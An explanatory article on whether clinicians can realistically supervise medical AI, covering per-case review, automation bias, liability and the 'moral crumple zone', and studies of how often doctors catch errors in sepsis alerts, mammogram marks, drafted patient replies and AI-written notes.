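# Can clinicians realistically supervise medical AI? Blame, human limits and task design

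## What is a clinician asked to do when supervising an AI system?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that finds patterns in large sets of health data and applies them to new patients. Hospitals use it to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, mark suspicious areas on scans, and write notes and letters. The software makes mistakes, so hospitals and regulators commonly require a supervising clinician, such as a doctor or nurse, to check what it produces before it affects a patient. People in the field call this keeping a "human in the loop". When the clinician must check every output before use, "per-case review" is a more exact name. Supporters consider this check an important protection for patients. Critics say clinicians often lack the time, information or authority to do it properly, and then mainly serve to take the blame when something goes wrong.

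AI is now common in everyday medicine, at least in the United States. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72 percent of responding doctors used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48 percent in 2024 and 38 percent in 2023. (The association's headline figure of 81 percent also counts doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.) The most common use was research summaries, at 39 percent, while 19 percent used drafted replies to patients' messages and 17 percent used AI to assist with diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November survey by Doximity, a networking company for doctors, in which more than half of physicians said they use AI daily. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology, found that 71 percent of hospitals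 used predictive AI in 2024, most often to forecast risks for inpatients.

Doctors and hospitals reported those figures about themselves, but usage data from one product are consistent with them. OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions, had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of the queries concerned clinical decisions.

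### From patient data to a signed result

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, describe what they call the standard model. An algorithm combines electronic data about a patient into a recommendation, meaning an output that states what to do or conclude. The clinician weighs the recommendation against other information, including what they learn from examining and talking to the patient, and then either accepts it or replaces it with their own decision.

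A medical AI system may produce a recommendation, a risk score, a mark on an image or a page of text. When the output is text, the clinician can edit it as well as accept or reject it. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes clinicians who "accept, reject, or revise" what the software produces, and calls the clinician the "final filter". In the agency's view, the clinician's job changes from making diagnoses or writing letters to reviewing them. Whatever the clinician chooses, the result goes into the record or to the patient under the clinician's name.

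### A sepsis alarm, a mammogram and a drafted message

Sepsis is a dangerous condition in which a whole-body inflammatory response makes organs fail. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a US hospital that used a sepsis alarm called the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). TREWS continuously calculates each patient's risk from the electronic record. When an alert appears, the physician has to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. The screen lists the measurements used in the calculation, with a star beside those that counted most.

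To check whether the alarm is wrong, the physician can start with the patient's measurements. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* describes a simpler, rule-based alarm that uses temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, white blood cell count and blood lactate, among other measurements. But rereading the measurements is a weak test, because they also produced the alert. The physicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed relied on going to see the patient. One said the system "can't help you with what it can't see." The hospital's version held back each alert until the record contained a sign of organ trouble, so that staff would have something to verify.

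Clinicians supervising TREWS, a sepsis alert system, mostly reject false alarms. Over two years in five hospitals, they confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. The system also flagged only 82 percent of the patients who had sepsis. Clinicians had no alert to accept or reject for the other 18 percent, so they could discover the mistake only if they examined those patients for another reason.

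A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast, and screening programmes take them mainly from women without symptoms. Radiologists in these programmes read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes for Germany. The software in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and marks it on the image if the score passes a threshold, which is 60 by default but can be changed by the user. It also gives the whole examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The radiologist then decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

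Checking a mark made by the software means studying that spot in both standard views of the breast, along with the woman's biopsy history and any symptom she has mentioned. Swedish screening radiologists had this information available, according to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. Even with it, a radiologist may not be able to tell whether the mark is cancer, because some harmless features look like cancer and some cancers look faint, as *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* points out. The answer may come only from further tests or from a diagnosis years later. To catch a cancer that the software has not marked, radiologists must also search the whole image, just as they would without the software.

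In the last example, some hospitals use software to draft replies to the many messages patients now send their doctors through online portals. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of doctors at UC San Diego Health, where a draft usually appeared within a minute and the doctor clicked either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". One patient wrote that a knee had improved but an elbow hurt. The draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept only the opening sentence, explained that X-rays would probably show little unless there had been a fall or a blow, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first.

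To check such a draft for errors, a clinician has to compare it with the patient's question and the medical record, including the parts that the software never received. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model used at Stanford worked from the message, a few data fields such as age and allergies, and the last clinic note. An older test result or a specialist's letter could contradict the draft, and the clinician could not tell this from its wording. The San Diego doctors who had drafts typically spent about half a minute between opening a message and starting a reply, which leaves little time to search the record.

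In these early pilots, clinicians at Stanford used the drafts for about 20 percent of the replies where one was available, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that drafts nearly always needed editing before they were sent. Better models' drafts will presumably need less editing, which makes the check harder to observe, because a doctor may send a draft unchanged after a careful review or after no review at all. The software at San Diego added a line by default stating that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message, and this line appeared in a sample draft before any physician had touched it.

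### Three jobs under one word

People who call for "oversight" of medical AI usually mean several things at once. One is checking that the output is correct, such as whether this patient has sepsis or the marked spot looks like cancer. To do that, the clinician needs evidence independent of the AI's output and enough time to look at it.

Fitting the output to the patient is a different job, because acting on a correct output can still be wrong. Lawton and colleagues describe a system that recommends starting insulin for a person with diabetes. The recommendation may be sound on the recorded data, but the clinician may still decide against it after hearing about the patient's circumstances and wishes. In a similar case in San Diego, a draft offered to prescribe a drug in the strength the pharmacy had in stock. The doctor wrote back, worried that the dose was fairly high and could not be split,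 and asked what the patient thought. In this job, the clinician contributes knowledge that the software lacks and does not need to work out how the software reached its result.

The clinician also takes responsibility, which means answering for the result to the patient, the employer and perhaps a court. A person can take on that responsibility just by signing, without having done either of the other jobs. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* argues that responsibility should be divided, because a clinician cannot inspect the training data or detect alone that a system's performance has declined. Developers would answer for validating the product and its updates, hospitals for testing and monitoring it locally, and clinicians for interpreting the output in light of the individual patient.

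Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, observes that designers, patients and physicians have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what the human reviewer is for. A designer may want the clinician to make the whole system more accurate. A patient would probably prefer a doctor who puts that patient's outcome first, regardless of the effect on average outcomes, and may also feel that a decision by machine alone is undignified. Physicians have an interest in staying in control because their jobs and standing depend on it. Price warns that unless someone states which of these purposes the review serves, the conflicts can go unnoticed and nobody can tell whether the review has succeeded.

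### Four terms for judging the check

A system is opaque when its user cannot inspect how it got from data to output well enough to tell whether the output is right. AHRQ gives the example of a model trained on records in which most sepsis patients were in intensive care. The model may associate sepsis with the unit rather than with the patient's condition, and give a low score to a patient on a general ward who has clear symptoms. A physician who sees only the score cannot spot this error. A real system, the Epic Sepsis Model, had a comparable fault. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that it identified 87 percent of high-risk patients, but only 63 percent when tested on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53 percent on data from before they ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill came from the clinicians' own suspicions. The stars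 on the TREWS screen reduce opacity a little by showing which measurements counted most, but they do not show whether those measurements deserved the weight.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a radiologist might notice a faint distortion in one breast but pass the image as normal because the software did not mark it. AHRQ notes that time pressure and heavy workloads encourage this bias, and hospitals often buy AI to relieve heavy workloads. Automation complacency is a related problem in which the radiologist has grown so used to a reliable system that they look less carefully and never notice the distortion.

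The detection rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the supervising clinician notices and corrects. AHRQ cites an evaluation in which 7.1 percent of AI-drafted replies carried a severe risk of harm, or about 71 in every 1,000. If clinicians caught and corrected 50 of those 71, the detection rate would be about 70 percent and 21 dangerous messages would reach patients. Almost 98 percent of the messages sent would still be free of that danger, and a manager who looked only at that figure would conclude that the check worked very well.

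Clinicians can also make things worse through a wrong override, which turns a correct AI output into an incorrect one, as when a radiologist dismisses a mark over a real cancer. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* suggests how easily this could happen. It looked back at cancers eventually found by screening in women whose two previous examinations had both received high scores from two AI models. Four years before diagnosis, the models had marked the right place in 61 and 57 percent of cases. Radiologists classed 89 percent of those earlier images as normal or as showing only minimal, non-specific signs. Because every woman in this group later had cancer, the study cannot show how many similar marks are false alarms, and a radiologist who acted on all of them might recall many healthy women. The detection rate therefore means little without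 the number of wrong overrides, since a radiologist could catch every false mark simply by dismissing all marks, including the correct ones.

### Why per-case review became the default

In a World Endoscopy Organization survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3 percent of patients considered it necessary for the specialist to oversee AI during an examination of the gut. This is evidence that oversight reassures patients, but it doesn't show that oversight catches errors.

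Developers also have a commercial reason to favour it. Lawton and colleagues point out that a product positioned as support for a clinician, rather than as a diagnostic tool, is cheaper and quicker to bring to market because it faces a different approval process. The US Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, provided that it only informs professionals and gives them enough information to evaluate its recommendations. Price notes that the exemption presupposes professionals with the time, training and inclination to evaluate them.

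The arrangement also requires little change from existing institutions. Doctors are already responsible for decisions they make using laboratory tests, colleagues' opinions and ECG machines that print an automatic reading, so an AI output can be treated as one more piece of advice. Under NHS England's guidance, a healthcare professional must make the final decision. The World Health Organization holds that humans should remain in control of medical decisions, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* sets out. Many clinicians agree with this division of responsibility. The physicians who used TREWS, for example, saw diagnosis and treatment as ultimately their own responsibility.

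Official bodies have been much less specific about the conditions in which clinicians do this checking. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on software that writes up consultations, found that the guidance makes clinicians responsible for accurate notes, but few of the documents state how long a careful review should take or how clinics should protect time for it.

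## Why do critics say this arrangement sets clinicians up to fail?

Bodies that hold clinicians responsible for AI sometimes acknowledge in the same document that clinicians have limited insight into how it works. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors. In it, the federation holds physicians "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm, but acknowledges that they may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation.

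Critics see this as unfair. Put together from several authors, their argument runs as follows:

1. Hospitals and regulators make the clinician the final safeguard against the AI's errors.
2. To catch those errors, a clinician needs time, evidence independent of the AI, some knowledge of how the system fails, and the authority to overrule it. Clinicians often lack at least one of these.
3. The people who deploy the system know this, or should know it.
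4. It is unfair to hold people responsible for failures they had no real chance of preventing.
5. The clinician therefore carries responsibility without control, and the people who set up the arrangement are treating the clinician unfairly.

Evidence can show whether clinicians are the final safeguard, whether they have what they need to catch errors, and what deployers know. But what deployers *should* know depends on how much care we expect of a hospital or a software company. The premise about fairness is moral, so no experiment can settle it. Someone could accept that clinicians miss most AI errors and still want them to answer for the result, because patients need somebody to be accountable. If clinicians turned out to catch nearly every error, the argument would fail even though its moral premise was sound.

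### From a reactor control room to the hospital

The best-known name for this pattern, the "moral crumple zone", comes from outside medicine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined how journalists and official investigators assigned blame after accidents with automated systems. The term borrows from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the moral version, a human operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology.

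One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the water in one cooling circuit, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators judged the level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed "human error", and a presidential commission later wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Yet the pipe the workers were trying to unclog had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had kept the reactor running.

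A physician who sees only a sepsis score also has to correct a machine based on what it displays, but can at least examine the patient.

Operators do not always take the blame for such accidents. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because investigators had months to find the software error before the public heard of the accidents, and partly because the technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. If that is right, requiring a clinician to review every output makes the clinician easier to blame, because they appear to have had a chance to stop the error.

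Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. The argument is not against automation itself, which Elish accepts has made flying much safer.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) explains why regulators keep putting people in this position. An old method for dividing up work lists what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). Software is fast and consistent but fails in unfamiliar situations, while people are slow and inconsistent but can adapt, so adding a person seems a natural way to fix the machine's faults. The paper calls this the MABA-MABA trap because the combination develops faults of its own. People start to approve outputs without looking, lose skills they no longer practise, or overrule the machine in biased ways. It is also somewhat circular to ask people to monitor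 a system that is supposed to improve on human performance.

Their account of the Boeing 737 Max bears on what deployers know, because Boeing knew what information the pilots lacked. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had knowingly misled the US aviation regulator about that system, which left the pilots' training materials without adequate information.

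That was one company's misconduct, and the evidence about hospitals is much thinner. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* cites an older survey in which 27 of 29 chief medical officers reported malfunctions in their decision-support software. These officers knew that the software failed, but they may not have known that clinicians would miss the failures.

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warn in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* against relying too heavily on clinicians' watchfulness, because people are prone to error. Their paper appeared in JAMA, one of the most widely read medical journals, so it is now harder to claim ignorance of the problem. One reason people make mistakes is automation complacency, which AHRQ associates with highly reliable systems. If one output in 200 is wrong and a doctor reviews 20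 a day, the doctor will encounter an error about once every two working weeks, and less often as the system improves.

Lawton and colleagues narrowed the crumple zone, an idea about blame in general, to medicine and legal liability. They argue that a clinician can become a "liability sink", absorbing liability for a recommendation they had little say in, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. In their example, a system that recommends diabetes treatment might be less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and a clinician who knows nothing about the training data cannot allow for this. The recommendation may also make the clinician doubt their own assessment. Deciding before seeing the recommendation helps only if the two agree, because a disagreement leaves the clinician with the same problem as before.

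Critics also point out a psychological harm. Clinicians involved in a patient safety incident often feel responsible even when the organisation is at fault, and some suffer depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the incident can help them cope, but that is difficult when nobody understands why the AI system went wrong. The paper's declaration of competing interests describes Lawton, head of clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, as "a potential liability sink".

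All of this assumes that a suitable clinician is there to do the checking. Michigan Law, which interviewed Nicholson Price about *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025), reports that he considers clinicians "often unavailable, ineffective, or both" in this role. They are ineffective because they are short of time and prone to automation bias, and because many of them trained before such systems existed. As for availability, a tool that does the work of an ophthalmologist could help a clinic that has none, but not if an ophthalmologist must double-check every answer.

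Price also explains how so much of the work ends up with the individual clinician, as summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many systems before sale, but its guidance leaves clinicians to examine the basis for each recommendation. Hospitals are supposed to test systems locally, but smaller or poorer ones lack the staff. Any remaining errors reach the clinician, who sometimes cannot look up the relevant facts. Fewer than 5 percent of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with information on the racial make-up of their data, so the clinician in Lawton's diabetes example would probably not have found it.

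### Two papers from 2026

In May 2026, The BMJ published this argument under a title that calls the clinician in the loop "a flawed solution". *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) begins with an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags the same lump as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor follows the tool, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If the doctor overrules it, they must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. And if the tool was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

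This doctor has independent evidence and has used it, but overruling the tool is riskier for the doctor than following it, while the patient bears most of the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. Neither more training in AI nor a longer appointment would change that. The example therefore supports the argument that a clinician may suspect an error and still have good personal reasons to let it through, which complaints about time and attention tend to leave out.

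Toro-Tobon and colleagues object mainly that the arrangement shifts work and risk from developers to doctors. They argue that it depends on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and reliably correct complex AI systems at the same time.

Three weeks later, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, made a broader criticism in The Lancet. They agree that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from examining AI outputs seriously, and call the human check "symbolic reassurance". They also argue that AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no single biased doctor could, and that a lone reviewer who is assumed to be neutral will not notice the harm, especially to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

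One reason to take this criticism seriously is that clinicians cannot detect some errors by reviewing cases one at a time. Suppose a system misses 5 percent of cancers in most patients and 10 percent in older women from a particular minority. A doctor who sees a handful of these women each year cannot detect the difference, however carefully they review each result, because it shows up only when someone compares many patients.

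Abulibdeh and colleagues also write of "institutional complicity". They argue that the safeguard, which Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe as not working, is convenient for institutions because it shifts blame for an organisation's failure onto an individual. They want liability to move to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and affected communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems. They also consider constant human review unrealistic in low- and middle-income countries, where a clinician may have an extraordinarily large number of patients and few diagnostic resources. Requiring it there, they say, may even add to the risk.

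Showing that the check often fails is not enough to prove complicity. An institution can benefit from an arrangement without having chosen it for that reason, and many hospitals presumably require a clinician's signature because they always have. However, *From Algorithm to Bedside* notes that manufacturers often disclaim legal exposure that the ward clinician still carries, so those manufacturers have clearly thought about who will bear the risk.

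### Doctors already trust things they cannot inspect

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that medicine has never depended on understanding every tool. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a version of this reply, according to which opaque decisions are "commonplace in medicine" because doctors often do not know how a disease develops or why a treatment works. They rely on it because trials show that it does. An intensive care physician interviewed for *Building a house without foundations?* made the same comparison with anaesthesia monitors, whose algorithms are patented: "We just get a number." (The physician added that a skilled user can look at the raw brain-wave signal and form an opinion.)

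This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a doctor must understand an AI system before using it. It is a weaker defence of making the doctor the final safeguard, partly because evidence about an AI system may not carry over to a new place. Drug trial results usually apply reasonably well elsewhere, whereas a machine-learning model can perform much worse in another hospital in the same city. Price gives the example of a program for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that did well at the hospital where its developers trained it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings.

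The comparison with laboratory tests also leaves out who does the checking. When a doctor orders a potassium level, the laboratory verifies the analyser with control samples, and the doctor has to notice when a result makes no sense for the patient. A colleague who gives a second opinion can answer questions about it and is professionally responsible for it. Doctors can safely use opaque tools partly because other people guarantee them, and critics want a similar arrangement for medical AI.

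### Is a partial check better than none?

Even a weak check might catch some errors that would otherwise reach patients. Crootof and colleagues give an example from outside medicine. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment insurance fraud. An audit found that 93 percent of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a human reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and the reviewers still let through far too many false accusations, but the accused were probably better off with a reviewer than without one.

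*Human-AI collaborative generative AI for comfortable care* describes a medical example, a pilot of a chatbot for patients recovering from surgery. Of ten problems that might have needed urgent treatment, the chatbot failed to label three adequately, including symptoms that suggested a blood clot in a deep vein. A nurse reading those conversations would have had these errors to catch.

But whether a partial check helps depends on how often the AI is wrong, because clinicians also spoil some correct outputs. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides. The check reduces the total number of errors only if

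*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

If 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a clinician who catches 40 percent of the errors removes 80, and does more good than harm as long as they wrongly change fewer than 80 of the 800 correct outputs. If only 10 are wrong, the same clinician removes 4 errors, and does more harm than good if they wrongly change more than 4 of the 990 correct outputs. This treats all errors as equally serious, although a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary scan. MIDAS was wrong so often that almost any reviewer would have improved it, but this reply becomes weaker as the AI gets better.

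*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that AI systems alone can outperform people with access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, though such tasks cover only part of clinical practice. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* reports a 2026 meta-analysis of clinicians working with language models, in which the results sometimes favoured the combination but were too imprecise to establish a general benefit. Rattan advises Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors in legal cases. In *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* (2025), Rattan expects that clinicians may increasingly be the ones who introduce errors, but insists that they remain essential for now.

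A weak check can also do harm that the formula leaves out, if a hospital skips other safeguards because it believes clinicians are catching the errors. Even where a partial check benefits patients and a hospital can reasonably ask doctors to catch what they can, it can still be unfair to blame them for everything they miss.

### Who answers to the patient?

The reply that I find hardest to dismiss is about answerability, and it does not depend on how many errors clinicians catch.

 

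UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 commentary by two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who expect AI to take over more and more of diagnosis. They argue that choosing a treatment is different because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and good medicine often departs from the technically correct answer. Someone has to take responsibility for that departure. A doctor who knows they will have to, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

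If hospitals removed the clinician and a bad decision harmed a patient, the software company might blame the hospital, and the hospital might blame the software. But Parsons and Rodman write that the clinician's ownership is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in how it turns out. A doctor who signs forty AI-written notes at the end of a shift does not meet that condition. Crootof and colleagues similarly write that a human may fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision.

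So this reply justifies holding a doctor responsible for the choice of treatment, which the doctor can think through and discuss with the patient, but not for a hidden fault in the software. Developers and hospitals could be responsible for that fault, although how easily a patient can hold them liable depends on the law of negligence and product liability.

### Impossible, or impossible as now arranged?

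Some critics of per-case review say clinicians cannot do it, whatever their working conditions. Others make the weaker claim that clinicians cannot do it as hospitals now arrange it, but could do much better with enough knowledge, time, authority and practical ability to intervene. Duke Health's *Comment* lists these four as conditions for meaningful oversight.

The strong claim is hard to defend in general. Physicians who used the TREWS sepsis alarm, for example, could go to the bedside and find evidence that the software did not have. The claim is much more convincing for errors that no single case reveals, such as lower accuracy in one group of patients. It also holds where the required specialist does not exist.

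Most of the critics make the weaker claim, at least about ordinary errors. Adler-Milstein and colleagues suggest design strategies to support vigilance, and Lawton and colleagues would leave the final decision with the clinician but change what the AI provides. Clinicians and others interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* made a similar distinction. They worried about having to cross-check every area an AI system highlights on a chest X-ray, but welcomed the idea of a system that looks for errors after a human has read the scan.

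The weaker claim, that clinicians could do the check under better conditions, places more blame on hospitals, even though it sounds more moderate. If no clinician could do the check, the mistake is requiring it. But if clinicians need only ten more minutes or a clearer right to say no, a hospital that withholds these is partly responsible for the errors they miss.

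## How often do clinicians catch AI errors?

Whether clinicians can check AI outputs reliably depends largely on what share of the errors they catch. Researchers can measure this only if they know which outputs are wrong, so in most experiments they plant the errors themselves, show doctors a mix of correct and incorrect outputs, and count how many incorrect ones the doctors miss. In the experiments that measured detection most directly, the share caught ranged from about a third to more than four fifths.

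### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that included practice in judging a model's answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases and could consult ordinary reference material and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registration, as reproduced by MedPath, describes the errors as subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

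Three physicians then marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

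These averages presumably cover all six cases, including the half in which the flawed group received sound recommendations, so they understate the effect of a wrong one. If the two groups did equally well on the sound recommendations, doctors in the flawed group chose the right diagnosis in only about 62 percent of the cases with a planted error. Not all of those correct answers mean that a doctor caught the error. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may have got the diagnosis right because they never saw the wrong advice.

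The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from being misled by wrong advice. It can't show how much the training helped, because every participant had it. It also can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, because both groups had AI advice.

### Wrong drafts of messages to patients

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) measured the detection rate more directly. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each doctor read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies until they were ready to "send". Four of the drafts contained errors.

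Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists four errors in AI-drafted messages. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth responded to a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as if the child had a stomach bug.

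On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the one about the child. One doctor corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the drafts, and 75 percent considered them safe to use.

Between 35 and 45 percent of the doctors sent the erroneous drafts unedited. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least one doctor in five must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of careful review would have misjudged these doctors.

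In a real clinic, a doctor can also ignore the draft and write the reply from scratch. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York City, whose overall rate of using such drafts was only 19.4 percent, close to the figure from the Stanford pilot. If clinicians mostly discard the bad drafts, fewer errors reach patients than the simulation suggests. But clinicians may have had other reasons for not using drafts, and the usage rate doesn't measure how often they missed errors in the drafts they did send.

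Doctors also have a practical reason not to check too closely. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend more time correcting AI replies than they would writing their own. If so, doctors can save time with the drafts only by correcting less.

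### Errors in AI-written visit notes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Its sellers can point out that a clinician signs every note, so it matters how often the drafts are wrong and how often the clinician notices the errors.

There is now a fair amount of evidence on how often AI scribes make errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some of them recorded British and American appointments and others invented. They found 13,678 possible errors and discarded the unimportant ones, which left 5,898. They then told two AI models from different families to refute as many of these as they reasonably could, and 618 remained. By that count, 31.3 percent of the 565 notes contained at least one error. Many errors concerned allergies or medication. Some notes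 contained an invented patient identity, and some notes of telephone calls recorded what the patient had said as findings from a physical examination.

Fox and colleagues found errors in 28 to 97 percent of sampled notes, depending on what they counted as an error. A separate evaluation by Asgari and colleagues makes the lower end look plausible. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians in that evaluation checked 12,999 sentences and found that 1.47 percent contained a hallucination, meaning a statement with no basis in the original data. They judged 44 percent of those hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If each note had 40 sentences and the hallucinations were spread evenly, somewhat more than a fifth of notes would contain a serious one. That estimate excludes omissions, which occurred at a rate of 3.45 percent.

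Doctors' own notes also contain mistakes, but they appear to be better overall. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the AI notes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

*From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training junior doctors to use AI scribes, points out that studies of these tools have measured documentation time and workload but not whether clinicians catch the errors. So a hospital that relies on clinicians to sign off on AI-written notes has no published figure for the share of errors they catch.

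The closest comparison is speech recognition, where the evidence is encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. People can evidently correct a machine's text when they review it properly. But a doctor who dictates a note has already decided what belongs in it and can recognise a wrong word. An AI scribe also omits some of what was said, and according to the same review, omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing.

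Careful editing also takes time. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At one draft per patient, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing.

### Wrong readings of images and heart tracings

*Augmentation or erosion* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on radiologists and wrong AI advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

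When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group rated 19.8 percent correctly, the middle group 24.8 percent and the most experienced group 45.5 percent.

This experiment tested only wrong suggestions, and radiologists also gain from correct ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies of clinicians reading scans with and without AI. Without AI, they found 66 percent of cancers and correctly cleared 82 percent of the cases without cancer. With AI, they found 79 percent and cleared 87 percent, although the improvement in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. On average, clinicians in these studies seem to have gained at least as much from the AI's correct outputs as they lost through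 its errors. The pooled figures do not show how many of those errors they caught.

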